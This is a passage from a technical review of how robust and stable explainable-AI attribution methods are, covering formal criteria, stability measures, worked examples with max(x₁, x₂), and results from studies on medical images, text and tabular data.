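For example, a sham method could ignore the model and return the input as the attribution. At (2, 3) it returns (2, 3), which scales to (0.4, 0.6), exactly the integrated gradients result. This agreement is accidental, and it fails at (3, 2), where the sham method gives (0.6, 0.4) and integrated gradients gives (0.429, 0.571), a distance of 0.343. However, the local half of EMR would not exclude the sham method. If d′ measures only the inputs, the explanations of two cases are exactly as far apart as the cases themselves, so the method passes the local EMR-1 and EMR-2 with suitable tolerances. Only the global EMR-2 excludes it, because the method gives the same attribution whatever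 the model is.

Schuster and Boge regard both criteria as necessary for trust. A method that fails EMR either gives unpredictably different explanations for similar cases or fails to distinguish different ones. If several methods pass EMR but contradict one another, nobody knows which to believe. Both arguments have exceptions, since a correct attribution for a linear model can be the same for every input, and methods that answer different questions may rightly disagree. Only a group of methods can pass or fail ER, so adding one bad method to a group of good ones makes the whole group fail, although the good explanations are as accurate as before. Checking EMR first reduces this problem by removing some bad methods.

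Schuster and Boge do not claim that passing both criteria guarantees a correct explanation. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) goes further and argues that robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful ones. Schuster and Boge's paper is conceptual and contains no new data. They point out that the experiments they cite show only that failing a criterion damages trust. They leave it to benchmark studies where the correct explanation is known to determine how strongly passing correlates with being right.

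### Two consequences

Schuster and Boge present the conditions separately, but the triangle inequality connects some of them. Under this inequality, which holds whenever d is a metric, the distance between two explanations is at most the sum of their distances to a third.

Suppose that z and z* are more than β apart, that the first method satisfies EMR-2, and that the two methods satisfy ER-1 at z*. Then

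κ < d(E(z), E(z*)) ≤ d(E(z), φ(Ê(z*))) + d(φ(Ê(z*)), E(z*)) < d(E(z), φ(Ê(z*))) + ε

and so d(E(z), φ(Ê(z*))) > κ − ε. This is ER-2 with γ = β and η = κ − ε. If κ is 0.5 and ε is 0.1, for instance, the methods' explanations of different cases must be more than 0.4 apart. The weaker version carries over too. If EMR-2′ holds with Δ and λ, and ER-1 holds throughout, then ER-2′ holds with Δ − ε and the same λ. A researcher who has established EMR-2 for one method therefore gets ER-2 from agreement alone, without a separate test, as long as the tolerance for agreement is smaller than the difference that EMR-2 guarantees.

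That condition can be hard to meet. The scaled integrated gradients result changes by only 0.057 between (2, 3) and (3, 2). If those inputs count as different, κ has to be below 0.057, so κ − ε is negative even with the strict tolerance of 0.1.

The second consequence concerns nearby inputs. Suppose two methods agree within ε at z, both satisfy EMR-1 with δ, and z* is less than α away from z. Then

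d(E(z*), φ(Ê(z*))) ≤ d(E(z*), E(z)) + d(E(z), φ(Ê(z))) + d(φ(Ê(z)), φ(Ê(z*))) < δ + ε + δ

If φ does not enlarge distances, as the last step assumes, the methods agree at z* within a tolerance of ε + 2δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, agreement at one input guarantees agreement within 0.2 at every input in its neighbourhood, so there is no need to test each one. Each further move to a neighbouring input adds another 2δ. After ten moves in total, the tolerance is 1.1, which is of little use because two non-negative attributions are at most 2 apart.

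Scaling attributions to sum to 1 can break the assumption about φ. The attributions (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) are 0.02 apart before scaling and 2 apart after. The guarantee therefore holds only if δ applies to the scaled attributions.

### A method that always returns the same map

A method that assigns (0.5, 0.5) to every input of every model satisfies EMR-1 perfectly, because the distance between any two of its explanations is zero. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues make this point in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) about a common stability measure, the largest ratio of change in the explanation to change in the input within a neighbourhood.

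ER-1 does not reliably exclude the constant map either, because two methods that both return it agree everywhere. On the small function at (2, 3), the constant map is 0.091 from the gradient, so at a tolerance of 0.1 the gradient agrees with the constant map but not with integrated gradients. At a tolerance of 0.3, the constant map agrees with all three methods.

EMR-2 does exclude it, because explanations must differ when two cases are more than β apart, but its explanations don't. EMR-2′ also excludes it, because the probability of similar explanations is 1, which can't be below any useful λ.

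Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, trained classifiers to predict levels of chronic malnutrition from regional data in Madagascar, then measured how much the attributions moved when they added small random changes to the inputs. They explained one classifier, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, with TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for such models. For some inputs where the classifier was almost certain, TreeSHAP assigned zero to all 83 features. An all-zero attribution cannot be scaled to sum to 1, so the calculation failed. They fixed this by adding 10⁻¹⁰ to every value before scaling, which turns every all-zero attribution into 1/83 for each feature, so any two of them match perfectly.

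After the fix, XGBoost with TreeSHAP scored 0.978 out of 1 for robustness, the highest in the study. Only some inputs had all-zero attributions, so these explain at most part of the score. But the researchers noticed them because a division by zero stopped the program, and the score alone would not have revealed them.

### Who sets the tolerances

Schuster and Boge leave the tolerances to context and do not say who should set them. Dembinsky and colleagues found that few existing evaluation metrics come with a clear threshold for a good explanation. A developer can therefore choose the tolerance after seeing the results. In the example, a developer who wants the gradient to pass can choose 0.3.

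One partial remedy, which Dembinsky and colleagues recommend for metrics in general, is to compare with random explanations. Suppose we draw two scaled attributions for two features at random, with the first feature's share equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. On average they are 0.667 apart. About 10% of such pairs are less than 0.1 apart, and about 28% are less than 0.3 apart. A tolerance of 0.3 would therefore accept more than a quarter of random pairs, which is a good reason to reject it for any application. This comparison gives an upper limit, but how far below it the tolerance should be still depends on the application.

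The tolerances for EMR also constrain one another. Suppose EMR-1 requires the explanation to change by less than 0.01 whenever cases are less than 0.1 apart. If 11 such steps lead from one case to another just over 1 away, the explanation changes by less than 0.11 in total. No method can then satisfy both EMR-1 and a second requirement with β = 1 and κ = 0.2.

### Whether a translation always exists

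Schuster and Boge admit that φ is not trivial to define but think a suitable one usually exists. Their example is Shap-CAM, which uses Shapley values to produce image heatmaps that can be compared with other heatmaps.

φ can lose information even when both explanations are heatmaps. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, each cell of Grad-CAM's grid covers 256 pixels, so attributions for single pixels have to be pooled to match. If φ sums the values in each cell, two pixel maps that highlight different edges within the same cells can become identical. The methods then agree more easily because φ has removed detail on which they might have disagreed. Scaling by the sum can also fail when attributions have mixed signs. For example, (5, −5) sums to zero, so it cannot be scaled.

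The difficulty grows as the formats differ more. Dembinsky and colleagues distinguish feature attributions from explanations by concepts, by examples, by simpler stand-in models and in natural language. Counterfactuals count as explanations by example. Suppose a user asks what would bring the output of the small function at (2, 3) from 7.5 to below 5. Lowering x₁ to just under 1.17 would do it, as would lowering x₂ to just under 2. The obvious way to translate each answer into an attribution is to give all the credit to the feature that changes, which yields (1, 0) and (0, 1). These are 2 apart, the greatest distance possible, so two correct explanations of the same prediction would fail ER-1 at any tolerance up to 2.

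## Stability of one method under small changes to the input

EMR-1, the requirement that a method explain similar cases similarly, is the easiest part of robustness to test. A researcher alters an input slightly, runs the method again and compares the two explanations. The result depends on how the researcher alters the input and how they measure the difference between explanations, and changing either one can reverse a ranking of methods.

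### Four measures

Let E(x) be the attribution for input x, and let ‖·‖ be ordinary straight-line distance. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the local Lipschitz estimate:

L(x) = max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all inputs x′ within distance r of x.

If L(x) is 5, changing x to some nearby input moves the attribution five times as far as the input. Small continuous changes make little sense for categorical data, such as a defendant's type of charge, so for such data L(x) is the maximum over only the real test examples within r of x.

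Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division and call the result max-sensitivity:

S(x) = max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖, over all inputs x′ within distance r of x.

Every x′ is within r of x, so S(x) is at most r · L(x). If cases differ only by input distance and S(x) is below δ, the method satisfies EMR-1 at x with α = r. Yeh and colleagues prefer S because L can be infinite for the gradient of a ReLU network, while S is finite whenever the attributions are bounded.

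L and S also depend on the scale of the attributions, since multiplying every attribution by ten multiplies both by ten. Two other common measures use only the order of the features. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked features that stay in the top k:

|T(x) ∩ T(x′)| / k, where T(x) is the set of the k features with the largest attributions.

Spearman's rank correlation compares the whole order. With n features, no ties, and dᵢ the difference between feature i's two ranks, it is

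1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

The rank correlation equals 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses. All four measures leave out how much the model's output changed, which the relative measures of Agarwal and colleagues take into account.

### Noise, corruption and worst-case search

Random noise changes every feature by a small random amount and shows how the explanation responds when the input moves in a typical direction. Natural corruption imitates the changes that cameras, scanners and file formats make to data, such as JPEG compression. A worst-case search looks within a fixed radius of the original input for the input that changes the explanation most while the prediction stays the same. This search can prove that an explanation is unstable but not that it is stable, because it may miss a worse input.

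Noise can also produce inputs unlike anything the model saw in training. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, avoid this for tabular data by moving each record slightly towards a typical real record nearby. They generate at least 100 such neighbours, discard those with a different predicted class, and average the Spearman correlations between the original record's explanation and those of the remaining neighbours. This average can hide a single neighbour whose explanation is reversed, which measuring the largest change would reveal. They also check whether nearby records have stable explanations, and treat a good score in an unstable region as uncertain.

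Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that someone can deliberately make barely visible changes to an image to produce almost any heatmap they choose, while the network's output hardly changes.

### A function with a kink

A ReLU network can compute the function f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) exactly, because max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The output is 1.00 at both (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00). These two inputs are only 0.014 apart, but the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41, which is 100 times the distance between the inputs.

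Shapley values with a baseline of (0, 0) change little. At the first input, x₁ contributes 1.00 if it is added first and 0.01 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.505. The value for x₂ is 0.495. At the second input the two values swap, and the ratio is 1.

| Method | At (1.00, 0.99) | At (0.99, 1.00) | Ratio | Ratio after scaling to sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 | 100 |
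| Integrated gradients | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 | 100 |
| Occlusion | (0.01, 0) | (0, 0.01) | 1 | 100 |
| Shapley values | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 1 | 1 |

Integrated gradients is no more stable than the gradient here, because the straight line from (0, 0) to each input stays on one side of the kink. Occlusion has a low ratio only because its attributions are tiny, and scaling them removes the advantage.

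Measures based on rank give yet another result. All four methods swap their first and second features, so each has a Spearman correlation of −1 and a top-1 overlap of zero. Shapley values, the most stable of the four by distance, are therefore as unstable as possible by rank. When two features are nearly tied, a negligible change that swaps their order counts as a complete reversal under a rank measure.

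The example also shows how L can become infinite. For the inputs (1, 1 − t) and (1 − t, 1), the gradient's ratio is 1/t, which is 1,000 at t = 0.001 and grows without limit as t approaches 0. The distance between the two gradients stays at 1.41, so max-sensitivity remains finite.

### Why gradients turn so quickly

How fast a gradient changes depends on the function's second derivatives. If H is the matrix of these derivatives (the Hessian) and δ is a small change to the input, then

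∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ Hδ.

For a linear model H is zero and the gradient never changes. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, used the next simplest case, f(x) = g(w · x), to show why inputs with many features are vulnerable. Each component of the gradient changes by the proportion

(w · δ) · g″(w · x) / g′(w · x).

If each feature can change by at most ε, then w · δ can be as large as ε Σ |wᵢ|. If the d weights have equal size and their squares add up to 1, this maximum is ε√d, whereas random changes of ±ε typically give about ε. A 224 by 224 image with one feature per pixel has d = 50,176 and √d = 224, so the worst direction has about 224 times the effect of typical noise of the same size.

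This model explains the gap between noise and worst-case search, but not why a heatmap highlights new places. In the model, every component changes by the same proportion, so the heatmap looks the same after scaling. Attribution can shift between features only if the function has several units whose slopes change by different proportions.

Dombrowski and colleagues gave a geometric account. All the inputs with the same output as x form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Moving along the surface leaves the output unchanged, but the gradient turns as the surface bends. On a circle of radius R, moving a distance s turns the perpendicular by s/R radians, so a tighter curve turns it faster. In higher dimensions, the principal curvatures describe how sharply the surface bends in different directions. If n(p) is the gradient at p scaled to length 1,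 and p and q are nearby points on the surface, then

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · D(p, q),

where λ is the principal curvature of largest absolute value in that neighbourhood and D is the length of the shortest path along the surface. This path can be much longer than the straight line between p and q, so two almost identical inputs may still have very different gradients.

For max(x₁, x₂), the inputs with output 1 form two edges of a square that meet at (1, 1). The two inputs in the example lie on either side of this corner, where the curvature is infinite and the gradient turns by 90 degrees. ReLU networks have many such corners because every unit creates a kink where it switches on. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore proved their bound for networks that use softplus, (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx)), a smooth function that approaches ReLU as β grows. In these networks, |λ| is at most β times a constant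 that depends on the weights. Replacing ReLU with softplus at β = 10 in the example changes the gradients to (0.525, 0.475) and (0.475, 0.525) and reduces the ratio from 100 to 5. Methods that smooth explanations use this effect.

The bound is an upper limit, so high curvature allows instability but does not guarantee it. The bound also applies only to the gradient. LIME and occlusion compare outputs at widely separated inputs, so their instability must be explained another way.

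### The first experiments

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola estimated L for seven methods, including LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and occlusion. They searched within a radius of 0.1 of each input, using an optimiser that chooses each trial input based on earlier results. They ran 200 trials per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. On a toy problem with two features, LIME and SHAP gave stable attributions for a linear classifier, but for a small neural network their attributions varied considerably between neighbouring inputs. On handwritten digits, small amounts of noise barely changed the predicted probabilities but sometimes changed the explanations greatly, especially those of LIME and occlusion.

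The search was too slow to run on more than a few photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. One photograph showed a bull mastiff, and the network gave that breed a probability of 0.7308. The search found an almost indistinguishable picture with a probability of 0.7307 and a clearly different saliency map. One example is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that methods that query the model on altered inputs are less stable than gradient-based methods. Some of LIME's instability may come from its own random sampling, which keeps the numerator of L from shrinking to zero as x′ approaches x. L can then become huge even if the change to the input had no effect.

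Yeh and colleagues found the opposite order on handwritten digits. A sampling version of SHAP had a max-sensitivity of 0.35, compared with 0.47 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for gradient times input. The two studies used different measures and differed in other details, so a ranking from one does not apply to the other.

Yeh and colleagues also measured infidelity, the average squared difference between the change in output that an attribution predicts and the actual change. One of their methods, designed to minimise infidelity when squares of an image are removed, scored 0.04 on ImageNet, while the gradient methods scored 0.15 to 0.25. It was also the least stable, with a max-sensitivity of 1.33 compared with 0.93 to 1.16 for the unsmoothed gradient methods, so choosing by stability alone would have ruled out the method that best predicted the network's behaviour on this test.

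Ghorbani and colleagues ran a larger experiment on 512 correctly classified ImageNet pictures. They compared the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a baseline back through the network. When they randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels before and after the change overlapped by less than 30% for all three methods. Two unrelated sets of 1,000 pixels would share about 2% in an image of 50,000, so the maps still had something in common. Searching for the worst-case perturbation changed the maps far more, though integrated gradients changed the least.

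The overlap figure overstates how much random noise visibly changes the maps. Ghorbani and colleagues report that noise shifted small patches but did not substantially change the maps' overall shape. They also measured how far each map's centre of mass moved, and this matched people's impression of change better than overlap or rank correlation did.

They also tested influence functions, which explain a prediction by the training examples that affected it most. The test set had 200 images of roses and sunflowers. After worst-case changes of at most 8 steps, only two of the five most influential training images remained in the top five on average. Random changes of about 10 steps lowered the rank correlation only to 0.8.

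Ghorbani and colleagues add that a gradient can be correct both before and after such a change, because it measures the network's sensitivity at one input, and that sensitivity may really differ at the changed input.

### Medical images

More recent evidence covers newer networks and methods. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods on four convolutional networks and four transformers, using chest X-rays of children, retinal scans and photographs of skin lesions. For natural corruption, they lowered the contrast, compressed the files as JPEGs or added grainy speckle noise. They also searched for the worst-case change to each of 100 images per method, allowing each pixel to change by at most 2/255 of its range and requiring the prediction to stay the same.

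The study compared the maps from before and after the input was changed in three ways. Pixel distance is the straight-line distance between the two maps, so lower is better. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images, and equals 1 if they are identical. The third measure, which the study calls agreement, is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two maps, after each map is averaged over windows of 3 by 3 pixels and scaled to sum to 1.

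The table gives the results for one convolutional network, ResNet50, on images of skin lesions. Grad-CAM++ and FinerCAM are refinements of Grad-CAM, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

| Method | Agreement, low contrast | SSIM, low contrast | Distance, low contrast | Agreement, worst case | SSIM, worst case | Distance, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.94 | 0.95 | 9.3 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 50.1 |
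| Grad-CAM | 0.90 | 0.92 | 11.7 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 50.2 |
| FinerCAM | 0.88 | 0.91 | 13.0 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 54.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.77 | 0.62 | 9.5 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 9.5 |
| Gradient | 0.82 | 0.36 | 16.4 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 17.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.78 | 0.73 | 7.2 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 11.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.74 | 0.52 | 12.8 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 16.4 |
| Gradient times input | 0.71 | 0.33 | 16.7 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 17.2 |

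The Grad-CAM family is the most stable by agreement and SSIM when contrast is lowered, but it loses much of that stability in the worst case. SmoothGrad is the most stable by all three measures in the worst case. The plain gradient looks fairly stable by agreement but very unstable by SSIM.

Some of these contrasts come from the measures themselves. Pixel distance tends to be larger for broad maps. If a map marks one block of 16 by 16 pixels with the value 1 and the block moves clear of its old position, 512 pixels change and the distance is 22.6. If a map marks ten scattered pixels and all of them move, the distance is only 4.5, even though the two maps again have no marked pixels in common. Agreement, in contrast, is too generous a measure for maps that spread credit over the whole image. Its formula gives about 0.99 for two maps filled with independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The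 gradient's worst-case agreement of 0.75 is therefore weak evidence of stability.

SmoothGrad's scores for ResNet50 hardly depend on the type of disturbance. Under lower contrast, JPEG compression, speckle and the worst case, its agreement stays between 0.75 and 0.78 and its distance between 9.5 and 9.6. Much of the measured difference may come from the random noise that SmoothGrad adds. Running it twice on the unaltered image would test this.

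Lower contrast is also the natural test least confounded by changed predictions, because it reduced ResNet50's accuracy only from 0.91 to 0.90. JPEG compression reduced it to 0.77 and speckle to 0.73. JPEG compression must therefore have changed the prediction for at least 14% of the images, and for those EMR-2 may require a new explanation.

Repetto and colleagues compared two explanation methods for transformers. AttnLRP passes credit backwards through the layers by fixed rules, while LibraGrad, which they combined with Grad-CAM++, corrects the gradients. On skin lesion images with a standard vision transformer, AttnLRP did better on all three measures in the worst case, with an SSIM of 0.95 compared with LibraGrad's 0.59. Under JPEG compression, AttnLRP did better on SSIM (0.76 to 0.42), but LibraGrad did better on agreement (0.79 to 0.59).

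AttnLRP's maps changed more under ordinary compression than in the worst-case search, which covered only changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. Compression can exceed this limit, so a method that is stable in that search may still be unstable on the files a hospital stores.

### Text

For text, whether an explanation method is judged stable can depend almost entirely on the measure used to compare explanations. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) tested LIME on a small language model that assigns diagnoses to short descriptions of symptoms. The researchers replaced words one at a time with close synonyms, kept the predicted class fixed, and looked for versions in which LIME's ranked list of important words changed. A search succeeded if the similarity between the old and new lists fell to a set threshold.

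They repeated this with several similarity measures. The Jaccard index divides the number of words that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. Spearman's footrule adds up how far each word moved. Rank-biased overlap compares the top word, then the top two, and so on, and gives earlier comparisons more weight. A lower value of its parameter p concentrates more of the weight at the top. Their "Kendall's tau" is, by their formula, a count of the positions at which the lists differ, so moving the last word to the top changes every position.

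A follow-up paper, *Quantifying True Robustness* (Burger, 2025), rescored the same results with partial credit for synonyms. The table gives the share of 50 searches that succeeded at a 50% similarity threshold.

| Measure | Exact words only | With credit for synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Position count ("Kendall") | 100% | 96% |
| Jaccard index | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule | 92% | 0% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 24% | 24% |
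| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.7 | 20% | 12% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 8% | 0% |

LIME therefore looks almost always unstable or almost always stable, depending on the row and column. The two columns in a row are based on the same texts, but the texts differ between rows because each measure guided its own search. In one case, the search changed "worried" to "alarmed" and "sick" to "sickly" in a patient's description of a rash. LIME's new list of features included the replacement words, but an exact comparison counted each one as a lost feature. Giving credit for synonyms raised the Jaccard index from 0.40 to 0.64.

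Burger concludes that earlier findings of instability based on the Jaccard index or Spearman's footrule are suspect. That is reasonable for a reader who wants to know which symptoms mattered, but a developer who suspects that the model reacts to particular words would still want the exact comparison. The size of the correction also depends on how one scores synonyms. Averaged over four thresholds, the Jaccard success rate on the symptom texts fell from 64% to 28% with a thesaurus and to 8% with word vectors, which give some credit to merely related words.

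Burger and colleagues attribute the near-total success under the position count to LIME's random sampling, with little contribution from the changed words.

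## Whether an unstable explanation is the method's fault or the model's

Stability experiments usually end with a verdict on the explanation method. The reasoning behind the verdict has two premises:

1. Similar inputs deserve similar explanations.
2. This method explains two similar inputs differently.
3. So the method is unreliable.

An experiment can establish premise 2, but premise 1 needs an argument. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that an explanation that is valid around a point should stay roughly constant near it, and that someone who wants to use it to predict the model's behaviour on nearby inputs needs it to hold there too. These are good reasons to want a stable explanation, but they don't show that a stable explanation would be correct. For example, the output of max(x₁, x₂) depends only on x₁ when x₁ is larger and only on x₂ when x₂ is larger. A method that reports slopes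 has to change its explanation where x₁ = x₂, because the same slopes would be wrong on at least one side.

### When the model changes its reasons

Real networks can behave like this too. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a two-stage model to label film reviews as positive or negative. The first stage selects about 20% of the words and the second sees only those words, so the selection shows which words the final decision used, without any explanation method. The researchers then searched for synonym replacements that changed the selection as much as possible while keeping the predicted label the same.

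With 10% of the words replaced, 31.8% of the reviews had a version whose selected words did not overlap with the original selection, even when synonyms counted as the same word. With 20% replaced, 50.5% did. A faithful explanation must differ between the two versions in these pairs. An ordinary network uses every word, so its reasoning may change less abruptly than that of a model limited to a few. But the result shows that an unchanged label is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning. Ju and colleagues point out that a two-label classifier would keep its label half the time even if its reasoning were random.

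Premise 1 is more plausible as the claim that inputs the model *processes* similarly should have similar explanations. Ju and colleagues suggest testing explanation methods on models trained to resist adversarial examples and leaving out low-confidence predictions. Both steps make similar processing more likely but don't guarantee it.

In some cases the method is clearly at fault. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes one involving a linear model that predicts diabetes progression using three of ten features. One version of SHAP estimates v(S), the output when only the features in S are known, by averaging the model's output over the training records that match the patient exactly on those features. If the patient shares no feature value with any other record, only the patient's own record matches, so v(S) equals the full prediction as soon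 as S contains one feature. Whichever feature comes first then receives the entire attribution, and averaging over all orders gives the ten features equal attributions. Tiny random changes to the data can make every value unique and so change the attributions in this way. Because the model is linear, its slopes are the same everywhere and cannot explain the change.

LIME has a similar problem with tabular data when it first sorts each feature's values into bins. Two almost identical records on either side of a bin's edge can get completely different explanations, even if the model is smooth.

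### Debugging a model or learning about the world

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raised the objection to premise 1 themselves. They imagine an image classifier that relies on the object and, for some images, on background noise. Whether the explanation should include the noisy pixels, they say, depends on its purpose. Someone debugging the model wants an exact account of what led to the output, including the noise. Someone who wants to understand both the model and the phenomenon it models needs the features that the model uses consistently across similar inputs. For that purpose, they argue, the explanation may have to be more stable than the model.

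This justifies premise 1 for the second purpose, but an attribution without the noisy pixels describes the model's typical behaviour near the input and may be unfaithful to its prediction for that input. Stability also doesn't separate real patterns from spurious ones. A classifier that recognises horses by a photographer's watermark may rely on it in every nearby image, so the watermark would stay in the most stable explanation.

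### Measuring change relative to the model

Agarwal and colleagues keep the ratio behind the Lipschitz estimate but change what it divides by. Their relative input stability is

RIS(x) = max ‖(E(x) − E(x′)) / E(x)‖ / max(‖(x − x′) / x‖, c),

where the outer maximum runs over nearby inputs x′ with the same predicted class, the divisions inside the norms go feature by feature, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Relative representation stability (RRS) replaces the change in the input with the change in a hidden layer's activations r:

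RRS(x) = max ‖(E(x) − E(x′)) / E(x)‖ / max(‖(r(x) − r(x′)) / r(x)‖, c).

Relative output stability (ROS) uses the change in the class scores s before the softmax:

ROS(x) = max ‖(E(x) − E(x′)) / E(x)‖ / max(‖s(x) − s(x′)‖, c).

Lower values mean more stability in all three. The choice among them matters a great deal for the Shapley values of max(x₁, x₂), which change from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.495, 0.505) when the input changes from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00). A network can compute this function with two hidden units that receive x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The difference x₁ − x₂ goes from 0.01 to −0.01, a relative change of 2, while the output stays at 1.00. With c = 0.001, this pair of inputs gives the following scores.

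| Measure | Relative change in explanation | Divided by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIS | 0.028 | 0.014 (inputs) | 2.0 |
| RRS | 0.028 | 2.0 (hidden layer) | 0.014 |
| ROS | 0.028 | 0.001 (c, as the output is constant) | 28 |

Only RRS reflects the network's switch from one input variable to the other. The two inputs produce identical outputs, so ROS penalizes the method heavily for any change in the explanation. None of the three metrics can score the plain gradient here, because they divide by its attribution for x₂, which is zero at the first input.

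RRS counts two inputs as similar if one chosen hidden layer represents them similarly, although later layers may still treat them differently. It also requires access to the network's internals. All three measures use nearby inputs created by small random changes, so someone has to decide in advance how far "nearby" extends.

Agarwal and colleagues also state a bound, RIS < λ₁L₁ · RRS, where L₁ is an upper bound on how much the hidden layer can stretch distances and λ₁ = ‖r(x)‖ / ‖x‖. It held in their experiments, but it fails for the pair above, where the right-hand side is about 0.016 and RIS is 2.0. The proof wrongly equates dividing feature by feature with dividing by the length of the whole vector.

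In their experiments on credit, bail and income data, SmoothGrad was the most stable method by RRS and ROS, ahead of the others by 12.7% on average. However, SmoothGrad's noise had the same setting (0.05) as the noise that generated the nearby test inputs, so the test suited it unusually well. The three measures remain in use, and *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) lists them among the established ones.

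### Inputs that get similar scores

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, change which inputs enter the comparison. If F is the score of the predicted class before the softmax, they call x̃ similar to x when

|F(x) − F(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x̃‖ ≤ ρ.

Output-similarity robustness (OSR) is the average distance ‖E(x) − E(x̃)‖ over such inputs, so lower is better. The researchers train a separate generative adversarial network for each image to find these inputs. One network generates pictures, and another is trained to distinguish them from about 1,500 copies of the original. Additional terms in the training objective control the score F and preserve the predicted class.

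They tested the measure on handwritten digits, CIFAR10 (small colour photographs) and chest X-rays. For each dataset, they trained one model well and another for only one or two passes through the data.

| Model | Digits | CIFAR10 | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 99.1% | 83.9% | 94.5% |
| Badly trained | about 69% | 56.9% | 76.5% |

They argue that a measure that captures only the weaknesses of explanation methods should rank the methods in the same order for both models. OSR did so on every dataset, but an existing sensitivity measure, which compares the explanations of nearby inputs in the same class, did not. On CIFAR10, the sensitivity measure ranked integrated gradients last for the good model and fourth for the bad one. On X-rays, guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, fell from third place to last.

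A constant ranking of methods across models is weaker evidence than it seems. OSR measures distances between unscaled attributions, so a method that produces small attributions will tend to score well on any model. A method that returned the same map for every input would always get a perfect score.

The definition of similarity also has gaps. The two inputs to the max function have the same output, so they are similar for any δ, and OSR would count the gradient's correct change as instability. The experiments used a δ of 5, which is large because lowering one score by 5, with the others fixed, cuts the odds of that class against any other by a factor of about 150. The training objective, as published, pushes the score down until it is at least δ lower, and only the requirement that the class stay the same limits the drop. The objective also doesn't enforce ρ and relies on the copies to keep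 the generated images close.

Kiourti and colleagues also measured fidelity, the correlation between the attributions of removed features and how much the output falls when those features are removed. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, while integrated gradients and gradient times input had low robustness but higher fidelity. This counts against the argument in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful ones, although measuring fidelity on altered inputs has its own problems.

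### Bounds from the smoothness of the model

A further approach is to work out how much instability the model could account for. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, call a model f probabilistically Lipschitz with constant L if

P[ |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖, given ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r ] ≥ 1 − α,

where x and x′ come at random from the data. In words, for nearly all pairs within distance r, the output changes at most L times as much as the input. They define a method's astuteness in the same way, as the probability that

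‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖, given ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r.

The link between the two is easiest to see for occlusion. Write x₋ᵢ for x with feature i removed. The attributions of feature i at x and x′ differ by

[f(x) − f(x′)] − [f(x₋ᵢ) − f(x′₋ᵢ)].

If the Lipschitz condition holds for both brackets, each is at most L‖x − x′‖, so one feature's attribution changes by at most 2L‖x − x′‖. The distance between the attribution vectors for all d features is at most √d times that, so λ = 2√d · L. Khan and colleagues prove the same λ for SHAP, and √d · L for RISE, which averages the output over random masks that leave the feature visible.

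The function max(x₁, x₂) has L = 1 and d = 2, so λ is 2.83. Occlusion and Shapley values are within this bound, since their explanations moved exactly as far as the input. The gradient moved 100 times as far as the input, but the theorems don't cover it, because limiting how fast the output changes doesn't limit how fast its slope changes.

These bounds can sometimes show whether the model or the method is at fault. If a program's SHAP values change by more than the bound allows for a model whose L is known, the program's approximation is at fault, because exact Shapley values could not change that much. But for an image with 50,176 features, λ is 448L, so few violations are likely, and a change within the bound could come from either the model or the method. The proof also requires the model to be smooth on inputs with features removed, and these inputs may be unlike any in the data. For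 SHAP, Khan and colleagues allow for this with a higher probability of failure.

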